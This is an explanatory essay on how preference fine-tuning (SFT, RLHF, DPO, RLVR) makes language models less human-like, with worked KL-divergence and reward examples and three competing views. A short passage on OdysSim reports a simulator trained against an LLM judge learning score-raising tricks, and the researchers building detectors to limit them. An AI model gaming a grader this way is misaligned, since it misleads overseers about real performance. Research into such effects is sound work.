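# How preference fine-tuning makes language models less human-like, and what that means for safety plans based on imitating people

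## How models are trained first to predict people and then to please them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. In the first, they train the program to predict text, most of it written by people, as accurately as it can, which produces a base model. In the second, called post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it to give answers that people, or automatic graders standing in for them, rate highly.

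A good base model reproduces what people would write, including their mistakes, while an assistant should give good answers, even though people often don't. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on transcripts of psychological experiments. Base models predicted the participants' responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. Researchers disagree about whether training on preferences inevitably causes this loss or only does so with current methods. The answer matters for AI safety proposals that would make an AI trustworthy by having it act as a person would.

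### Predicting the next token

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and a typical training text at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. At each position in that text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss. To write, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature makes the draw favor the most likely tokens more or less strongly; at 1 it leaves the learned probabilities unchanged.

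It is not obvious that a low loss means a good imitation, so take a case with two outcomes. Suppose that in the training text "She ordered a cup of" leads to "tea" 70 percent of the time and to "coffee" 30 percent. A model that gives "tea" the probability q pays, on average,

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The model's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q, the probability it gives "tea", is 0.7, matching the word's frequency in the text. The loss is 0.69 for an even split, 0.76 when q is 0.9, and 1.39 when q is 0.99. If the model instead had to name a single next word, it would do best to say "tea" every time.

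The cost above that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the possible outcomes y,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is zero when P and Q agree on every outcome and positive otherwise. If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's, the average loss is KL(P ‖ Q) plus the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove (0.61 in the "tea" example). Lowering the loss therefore means reducing the model's divergence from human text. The model that put 0.9 on "tea" has a divergence of 0.15.

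The order of the two distributions matters a good deal. If a model never produces "coffee", KL(human ‖ model) is infinite, because people sometimes say "coffee" and the model gives it zero probability. In the other order, KL(model ‖ human) is only 0.36. Next-token training uses the first order, so it very heavily penalizes a model for leaving out what a minority says. The penalty in preference training, described below, uses the second order, so it is fairly small when a model drops the minority answer.

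In practice, a model of finite size only approaches the match. The training text is also no longer purely human. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model family from the Allen Institute for AI and release its intermediate versions and training data. After up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, they trained the base model on 100 billion more, deliberately including instructions with answers and step-by-step reasoning from other models such as GPT-4.1. The result is still a base model, because it was trained only to predict the next token, but some of the text it learned to imitate came from other assistants.

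### A crowd of writers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the people who wrote the training text have varied goals, priorities and skills. A base model learns to match the overall mix of what they write. If half the residents of a town always order tea and the other half always order coffee, a model that orders each half the time matches the town perfectly but behaves like none of its residents. A prompt that opens like a doctor's letter shifts the model's predictions towards what doctors write, but context rarely narrows them to what one particular person would write.

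*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people predict the next token of web text. One experiment scored their top guess, and another scored the probabilities they assigned. People did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large. So a model can predict human text better than any human could, and that skill alone does not make it resemble a human.

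### From base model to assistant

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following an instruction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to address this mismatch in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the paper's sequence of training stages as standard, though developers of commercial systems repeat the sequence with new data.

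The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote model answers; the resulting dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. The company then continued next-token training on those answers. The loss is the old one, so SFT is still imitation, but of a few selected people on their best behaviour. Often it is no longer people. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, the SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples from two other models, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

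Next come comparisons. The model produces several answers to one prompt and a labeller marks which is better, a judgement that is often easier to collect than a well-written answer. It records the winner but not the margin. OpenAI gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to them, that is, a second network that gives each answer a single score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

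P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The chance that labellers pick A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A leads by 1, and 88 percent when A leads by 2. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose 70 of 100 labellers prefer answer A to answer B. A's fitted score is then higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is the same whether every labeller wavered or the group split into two camps with firm preferences, because a single score per answer doesn't record who disagreed with whom. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

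The third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tunes the model against those scores. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With π for the model under training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model, the aim is to maximize

average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and the model's answers y. The second term is the KL penalty, and beta (β) is its strength: with a small beta the model can move far from the frozen copy. (Some papers use the inverse.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers on which it was fitted, and without the penalty the model could collapse onto single high-scoring answers. The frozen copy is normally the SFT model, not the base model, so the penalty holds the assistant close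 to the demonstrations and only indirectly to the wider crowd. Apart from that tether, nothing in the objective refers to what people would have written.

The method worked by its own standard, in that OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85 percent of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which ties each answer's reward to the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and under the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues substituted that ratio for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss becomes

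−log σ( β log [π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log [π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as w gains on l, relative to where both stood in the frozen copy, and the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round weigh most.

The preferences used in preference optimization don't have to come from people. To train the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters with answers from one with 0.6 billion, and labelled the larger model's answers as preferred. More supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse, but training it to prefer them to the smaller model's bad answers made it better. Olmo 3's predecessor, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also learned from synthetic preferences.

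The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution and returns 1 or 0, or it runs code against tests. In Olmo 3's version, the model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The developers dropped the KL penalty and report no resulting instability. They also included open-ended chat, which another model graded from 0 to 1, so this stage also partly trains the model to please a judge.

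Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the subject, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed, so the reward stayed flat until supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples produced attempts worth reinforcing. According to the book, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference optimization. A "post-trained" model can therefore have had many rounds of learning from human judgements or none.

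### Four kinds of human-likeness

A model can be like people in its predictions, its confidence, its range or its style. It predicts human choices if it assigns high probability to what people do, such as which gamble they take. Its confidence is reliable if the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. It has a human range if its repeated answers to the same prompt vary as much as different people's answers. It has a human style if its vocabulary, grammar and tone read like a person's.

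Training a model to predict human text can also make its confidence reliable, even though plenty of people are overconfident. Next-token prediction rewards the model for giving "tea" exactly the probability with which "tea" occurs, so a reader can take the resulting probabilities at face value, at least as predictions about the text.

None of the four properties guarantees the others. A model could have human range without human style if it ordered tea 70 times in 100 and coffee 30 times, as people do, but phrased every order in the same stiff, courteous sentence. A model that picked drinks at random from a long menu would have a wide range but predict people's orders badly. A model that answered every quiz question correctly, with full confidence, would be perfectly calibrated but would badly predict the answers of contestants who miss a third of the questions.

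Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A faithful imitator would assert it in about half of its answers. Nobody wants that from an assistant, though an assistant should be able to report that the misconception is common. The usual terms are descriptive, for how people do answer, and normative, for how they should answer by some standard. An assistant could in principle be normative when it answers for itself and descriptive when the question is about people.

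### Measuring the change

Five measures recur in the evidence:

- Negative log-likelihood is the next-token loss applied to human responses: minus the log of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, averaged over responses. Lower is better, and 0.69 on a two-way choice is no better than a coin flip.
- Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Binz and colleagues compute it between the negative log-likelihoods of a base model and its tuned version in each experiment, then average over experiments.
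- Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 to 1; a model that says "tea" 90 percent of the time, where people say it 70 percent, is at 0.2.
- Calibration error groups answers by stated or implied confidence and averages the gap, across groups, between confidence and the share of right answers.
- Embedding-based diversity turns each answer into a vector, placed so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and takes the average distance between pairs. A relative, the Vendi Score, gives the effective number of different answers, from 1 up to the number drawn.

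The last of these exists because a model can reword one idea sixteen times, and counting words would make the results look varied.

### Base model against finished assistant

Many studies compare a base model with the finished assistant made from it. This comparison is easy to make because developers often publish only those two versions. Binz and colleagues use this method with instruction-tuned, reasoning and vision models. The difference they measure is real, but it is the combined effect of SFT, any preference optimization, any reinforcement learning and the data used in each, so the difference alone can't show what preference optimization contributed. If the base model was already trained on assistant-like text, as Olmo 3's was, the comparison may also understate how far the assistant has moved from human writing.

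Intermediate versions of a model let researchers measure it just before and just after a training stage such as DPO. Karouzos and colleagues do this along several of Olmo 3's training routes. They criticize earlier work for blaming particular methods for lost variety without separating the method from its training data. Their own comparison has some of the same problem, because the SFT stage of Olmo 3's direct-answer version starts from the reasoning version's SFT model, so the two routes differ in starting point as well as in data. The cleanest test would hold the starting model and the prompts fixed and change only the training objective.

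## Three views on whether imitation and preference training conflict

Researchers who agree that assistants are less human-like than base models still disagree about the cause and about whether the change is a loss. The structural view is that training for a high score must move a model away from the human distribution, however well developers do it. The contingent view is that today's data and methods cause the change, and better ones could avoid it. The normative view is that the training is meant to make models less human-like, because people make mistakes, lie and repeat falsehoods.

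The structural and contingent views contradict each other. The normative view is about what an assistant ought to be, so a person can hold it along with either of the other two.

### The structural view: a score and a distribution are different targets

A model that imitates people must sometimes give the less popular answer, but a model that only maximizes a score should always give the highest-scoring one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a slight majority can decide which answer that is. If 51 percent of labellers prefer one answer and 49 percent another, an accurate reward model scores the majority's answer slightly higher, and a model that maximizes the score gives that answer every time.

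The KL penalty softens this effect, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it adds another distortion by pulling the model towards the biases of the frozen copy. Better comparisons wouldn't remove this distortion, because it would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly. However, they measure distortion against the spread of labellers' preferences, which can differ from the spread of what people write.

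*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to the training objective. Under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty, the optimal solution to the RLHF objective tends to concentrate on one kind of answer. "Collapse is the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution," GX-Chen and colleagues write in a summary of the work. This does not depend on the optimization algorithm, so a better optimizer would only produce collapse more reliably. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure toward collapse to the objective, specifically to maximizing average reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and developers have to tune its strength carefully.

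Part of the case for a conflict doesn't involve rewards. A predictor has to be ready for any continuation of any document, whereas a model writing a long answer has to settle on one and keep it coherent. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that RLHF-tuned models do this using implicit blueprints, stretches of text that recur across answers to the same prompt and structure the rest of each answer. Giving those stretches more probability leaves less for documents that lack them. Li and colleagues therefore think the trade-off may remain even as alignment techniques improve.

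Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the base model's crowd of writers into a formula. Writing z for a possible speaker, with particular beliefs, moods and goals,

P(utterance | context) = Σ P(z | context) × P(utterance | z, context)

where the sum runs over speakers. It is as if the model first picked someone who might plausibly be talking and then wrote what that person would say. Developers of assistants want one consistent voice, so post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. That consistency makes an assistant dependable, and it also makes it a poor stand-in for a population.

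Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) defend a more cautious version of this view in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. Human evaluators approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but people in real negotiations also bluff and retaliate. They argue that a single reward model that encodes the evaluators' approval can't also preserve the full distribution of human behaviour. They write that the trade-off "may be inherent to current alignment methods", and leave open whether new methods or much larger models would avoid it.

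Several of these researchers also propose fixes. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the starting model seldom gives, so that all the good answers become about equally likely. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's answers match the reward model's preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each answer's reward by its current probability, which makes answers likely in proportion to their reward. The conflict they describe therefore arises from the usual objective, not from every objective that uses preferences. But none of these fixes is designed to match the distribution of human answers, so each could make a model more varied without making it more like people.

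### The contingent view: developers could train differently

SFT trains a model to predict the next token, so the model can lose variety during SFT without maximizing any score. If its examples all come from two teacher models, it learns the narrow range of those two. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the loss of variety depends on the make-up of the training data as well as the method, and they advise developers who value variety to draw on many different models. They also partly accept the structural view, judging that data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but that raising its final level seems to require a different algorithm.

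Binz and colleagues ask whether the loss of human-likeness is a fundamental limit of post-training or a shortcoming of current techniques. As evidence that it is a shortcoming of current techniques, they point to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychological experiments. Fine-tuning made it better at predicting people, even on tasks absent from its training, and they call for post-training that combines this fidelity with the practical benefits of an assistant. Centaur is good evidence that further training needn't harm imitation fidelity, but because it was trained to reproduce human choices rather than to produce responses that labellers prefer, it is weak evidence that preference training can be equally harmless.

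Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, also change the goal of training. They attribute models' uniform, overly agreeable register to post-training for helpfulness, and instead train a base version of Qwen3 to simulate people. But a model can exploit a score for human-likeness too. When they used reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge, the simulator learned tricks that raised its score, and they had to build detectors to limit these tricks.

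The idea of repairing the damage from preference training goes back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a drop known as the alignment tax. They then mixed ordinary next-token updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which reversed much of the drop, and labellers liked the answers as much as before. Those benchmarks measure correctness, so this result doesn't show that the same mixture would preserve human errors or variety.

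### The normative view: an assistant shouldn't answer as people do

The researchers who first turned base models into assistants had good reasons to move away from human text. Ouyang and colleagues called the next-token objective "misaligned" and wanted a model that would be helpful (do the user's task), honest (not make things up or mislead anyone) and harmless. InstructGPT was an improvement by those standards. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it invented material 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

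The clearest case against imitation had appeared a year earlier in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which examined why language models generate false statements. When asked to multiply 1241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had learned too little about multiplication from its training text. It also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, an error that likely came from the training text, since people often make this claim. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. Better prediction of that text should fix the arithmetic errors but make imitative falsehoods more frequent.

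To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. To check whether the wording of the questions was causing the larger models' errors, Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on those versions. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with objectives other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make models truthful than scaling alone. They saw the same mismatch in models that learn offensive language from the web or bugs from programmers' code.

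On TruthfulQA, the best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions and the human participant on 94 percent. Lin and colleagues selected about half of the questions by dropping those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so 58 percent understates the best model's everyday accuracy. The 94 percent came from one person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. A faithful imitation of that person would have beaten every model in the test. TruthfulQA is therefore evidence against imitating the web at large, but much weaker evidence against imitating a careful individual.

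Those models are long out of date, but the motive still applies. In its constitution for its assistant Claude, Anthropic names non-deception and non-manipulation as probably the most important parts of honesty. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says Claude's standards of honesty should be "substantially higher" than those in many versions of human ethics. For example, Claude should not tell white lies, such as telling someone that it loves a disappointing gift. An assistant that told white lies as often as people do would be more human-like but worse by Anthropic's standards.

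Even the normative view doesn't justify every departure from human behavior. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, and it warns against "a homogenization of views" in society. Training that made a model overconfident, or gave millions of users the same opinion, would fail by the developers' own standards.

### Where the views part

**Does the objective force the change?** On the structural view, even a model that reaches the exact optimum with perfect preference data departs from the human distribution. A proof that covers the settings developers use would support this view, as would experiments in which better optimization moves the model further from that distribution. A preference-based objective whose optimum keeps the human distribution and still produces a useful assistant would support the contingent view. The answer matters little to people who hold the normative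 view, since they want a departure either way.

Measuring the loss in each sense of human-likeness would help decide between the three views. If predictions of human choices, confidence, range and style all get worse together, in every model family and on every subject, that would suggest a common cause such as the objective. If the loss is uneven and depends on what is in the training data, that would favour the contingent view. The normative view predicts that tuned models will differ from people mainly where people are wrong, dishonest or unkind. If they differ just as much where no answer is better than another, as with tea and coffee, then much of the change serves no purpose.

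**Which training stage reduces variety?** A loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would favour the contingent view, because developers could collect broader demonstrations. It could also fit the normative view if the demonstrators wrote better answers than people usually do. The structural view requires variety to fall when the model starts maximizing a score, and to do so across different datasets. This is hard to test if the model has already lost its variety during SFT, because the later stages have little left to remove.

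Preference tuning may erase human-like behaviour or only suppress it. A tuned model might concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any in particular (default collapse) but still take up others when told to (steerability). *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) draws a related distinction between emulating a population's opinions, by producing answers that vary as people's do, and estimating them, by describing how they are distributed. A model that estimates well but emulates badly retains information about how opinions vary but no longer reproduces that variation in its own answers. If a prompt or a little retraining restored the variation, that would favour the contingent view, and it would suit people who want an assistant to be normative by default and descriptive on request. If only going back to the base model restored it, that would favour the structural view.

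**Can one model serve both aims?** Kang and colleagues use two models. A base model writes several candidate replies, and an instruction-tuned model picks one without rewriting it. A single model that matched the best base models at imitating people and the best assistants at helping them would settle the question in practice in favor of the contingent view. If every improvement in one ability weakened the other, across many methods, the structural view would look right even without a proof. For someone who holds the normative view, two models are a good solution, because users get the assistant and anyone who wants to know what people would do can use the base model.

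## Whether the training objective forces models away from human behaviour

The structural view depends on what a perfectly trained model would do. The RLHF objective (average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the frozen starting model) has a known exact solution, which describes such a model. If the starting model matches people, the perfectly trained model departs from them whenever the reward favours some human answers over others. How far depends on beta and the reward, both of which developers choose.

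### The exact solution

Fix a prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and r(y) that answer's reward. The best possible model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and put that in place of the reward in the objective. For any model π, the objective then equals

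β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* scores higher than any other model. Training towards this solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller beta makes the growth steeper.

Now let h be the distribution of human answers, and suppose that the starting model matches it exactly. The divergence from people to the tuned model is

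KL(h ‖ π*) = log Z − (average reward of human answers) / β

In this case Z is the average of exp(r/β) over human answers. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average of exponentials is larger than the average of the exponents unless the exponents are all equal. So the divergence is zero only if every answer people give earns the same reward.

There is an exception, and it shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the starting model doesn't match people, and the reward is

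r(y) = β log [h(y) / π_ref(y)]

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can pull a model towards people. If the reward is log(h/π_ref) multiplied by the penalty's weight, where h is the distribution of human answers and π_ref is the starting model, the exponential in the formula for the best model cancels π_ref and leaves h. This reward is positive for answers that people give more often than the starting model does, and negative for answers that the model overuses. A developer could estimate it by training a classifier on equal numbers of human and model answers, since the log odds of the best possible classifier equal this log ratio. A reward for matching a known spread of human opinions would have a similar aim. In practice, reinforcement learning usually doesn't pull models towards people, because labellers judge which answer is better rather than how typical it is of people.

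### How slight majorities become near-certainties

When labellers split 51 to 49 between two answers, the fitted rewards differ by log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the best model gives the majority's answer 51 percent of the time at a beta of 1, 60 percent at 0.1 and 98 percent at 0.01.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set beta (β) between 0.01 and 0.1. It shows that when a share p of raters prefers an answer, the best model's probability for that answer is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), so these settings raise the raters' shares to between the 10th and 100th power. With an 80 to 20 split and a beta of 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million times.

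*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the starting model could give above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few answers. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be as low as one in a million, so the proof doesn't show that the model will give a realistic range of answers.

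The starting model adds another distortion. Suppose that 70 percent of people order tea and 30 percent coffee, that the starting model does the same, and that 70 percent of labellers prefer "tea". At a beta of 1, the best model outputs "tea" 84 percent of the time, because tea's popularity counts twice, once in the starting probabilities and once in the reward, which makes the odds 7/3 squared, or about 5.4 to 1. The divergence from people is 0.07. At a beta of 0.1, the model outputs "coffee" about once in 11,000 answers, and the divergence rises to 2.2.

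This double counting is the bias that Xiao and colleagues describe. The standard objective reproduces labellers' preferences only if beta is 1 and the starting model gives all valid answers equal probability, which no language model does. The bias can also favour the answer that fewer labellers prefer. If the starting model said "tea" only 10 percent of the time, training with the same labellers and a beta of 1 would raise that to just 21 percent.

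When the starting model strongly favours one answer, its bias can outweigh the preferences, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. To see how common such bias is, they drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since an answer's probability shrinks with every token added. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, so the experiment is better evidence about single strings of text than about minority opinions. A model could give any particular defence of coffee a tiny probability and still defend coffee in 30 percent of its answers, because there are many ways to word it.

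### Turning the penalty round

The KL penalty uses reverse KL and next-token training uses forward KL, which differ in the order of the distributions. The usual account, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that forward KL makes a model cover the whole target, while reverse KL lets it settle on one high-reward region. Some researchers therefore blame reverse KL for the loss of variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes using other divergences to keep variety in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead adds a term that matches the model's distribution directly to a target built from the rewards.

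GX-Chen and colleagues think that the contrast misleads here. It holds when a model is too simple to match its target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps must either straddle both or sit on one. A large language model can represent both humps, so minimizing either divergence leads it to the same target. What matters then is the shape of the target, and a weak penalty tends to make that narrow in both directions. With a forward penalty, the best model is

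β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where c is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the 51 to 49 case, this formula gives the majority's answer 60 percent of the time at a beta of 0.1, 89 percent at 0.01 and 99 percent at 0.001. Turning the penalty round slows the concentration but doesn't stop it.

Beta also determines whether a model favours familiar answers or high-scoring ones. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75, and another answer has a reward of 1 but is about seven times less likely under the starting model. The best model favours the familiar answer when beta is above 0.13 and the higher-scoring one when it is below. To make the answers in each pair equally likely, a developer would have to find a new value of beta for every pair.

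When two answers earn the same reward, however, the exponential factors cancel, so the answers keep the ratio they had in the starting model, whatever the value of beta. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse, since a correct but unusual solution to a mathematics problem stays unusual, but it is an advantage for imitation. If every sensible drink order earned 1 and everything else earned 0, the best model would still order tea and coffee in the ratio 70 to 30. With a very small beta, it would behave like people with their unacceptable answers removed. If 90 percent of human answers were acceptable, KL(model ‖ human) would then be only 0.11. Someone who holds the normative view could want this, because it removes falsehoods and keeps harmless variety. Most of the damage in the earlier examples comes from scoring acceptable answers on a fine scale and then dividing the differences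 by a small beta.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Labellers may also reward an answer just for being conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology that people like text more, and trust it more, when it is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and alpha (α) is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

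π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bias raises the starting probabilities to a power above one, so the more likely of two equally useful answers becomes even more likely. With an alpha of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1, the power is 6.7, which turns a 70 to 30 split between two equally good drinks into 99.7 to 0.3.

That value of alpha comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether raters favoured the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. Raters did tend to find that answer more helpful, with an alpha of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. A rise of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42 to 47 percent.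 In a separate check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability 52 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. However, the labels in one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it doesn't establish that familiarity is the reason, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more probable. The size of the effect is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated alpha from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer such as "tea". For answers of 200 tokens, using the average in the formula would lower the power from 6.7 to about 1.03, which is a very mild sharpening. Typicality bias probably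 contributes to collapse, but the HelpSteer estimate doesn't establish that it is the main cause in long answers.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke, and then picks among them. If a tuned model always gives its most likely reply, a request for one joke always returns the same joke, but a request for a distribution can return a varied list. They prove that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution if the model states the probabilities accurately.

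In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method, called verbalized sampling, made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did, on a measure based on embeddings. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates that it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. In a more direct test of human-likeness, models played people being asked to donate to a children's charity, and verbalized sampling brought the spread of their donations closer to that of the real participants. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on such conversations, though the simulated replies were still harder to read than human ones.

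The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. Asking for five items without probabilities produced 59 percent of verbalized sampling's average gain in diversity on stories, 66 percent on poems and 89 percent on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt that simply asks for all the answers. On simple questions, with up to 1,000 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 94 percent with the plain prompt and 92 percent with verbalized sampling. With either prompt, a tuned model can produce much more variety than it shows by default, so preference training must have left much of that variety in place.

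### Three objectives that keep more variety

If the objective causes the collapse, a different objective might prevent it. Xiao and colleagues asked which term, added to the reward, would make the optimal model's answers match the reward model's preferences exactly. They proved that the only such term, apart from additions that don't affect the solution, is a bonus of −log π(y) for each answer. The average of this bonus is the entropy of the model's distribution, a standard measure of how spread out it is. The optimal model then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which doesn't depend on the starting model. If 51 percent of labellers prefer an answer to the only alternative, the model gives that answer 51 percent of the time.

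In practice the starting model was useful, because almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and a reward model fitted to real answers can't be relied on to score gibberish low enough. OPT-1.3B trained with the pure entropy bonus had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step.) Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers that the starting model finds plausible, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B with a beta of 1, this cut the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Yet the answers were less varied, with lower entropy than under standard RLHF in all nine settings they report for that model.

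Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but separate two effects that the KL penalty combines. The penalty equals a cross-entropy, which keeps the model's answers plausible to the starting model, minus the model's own entropy. Standard RLHF gives both the weight beta. If the entropy has its own weight, λ, the best model becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) exp(r(y)/λ)

A developer can now keep β small without raising preferences to the 10th power. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.1, the model in the tea example says "tea" 72 percent of the time. The same change could undo typicality bias. Training on the biased reward raises the starting probabilities to the power (α + β)/λ. Setting λ to α + β makes that power one, so equally useful answers keep their original ratio.

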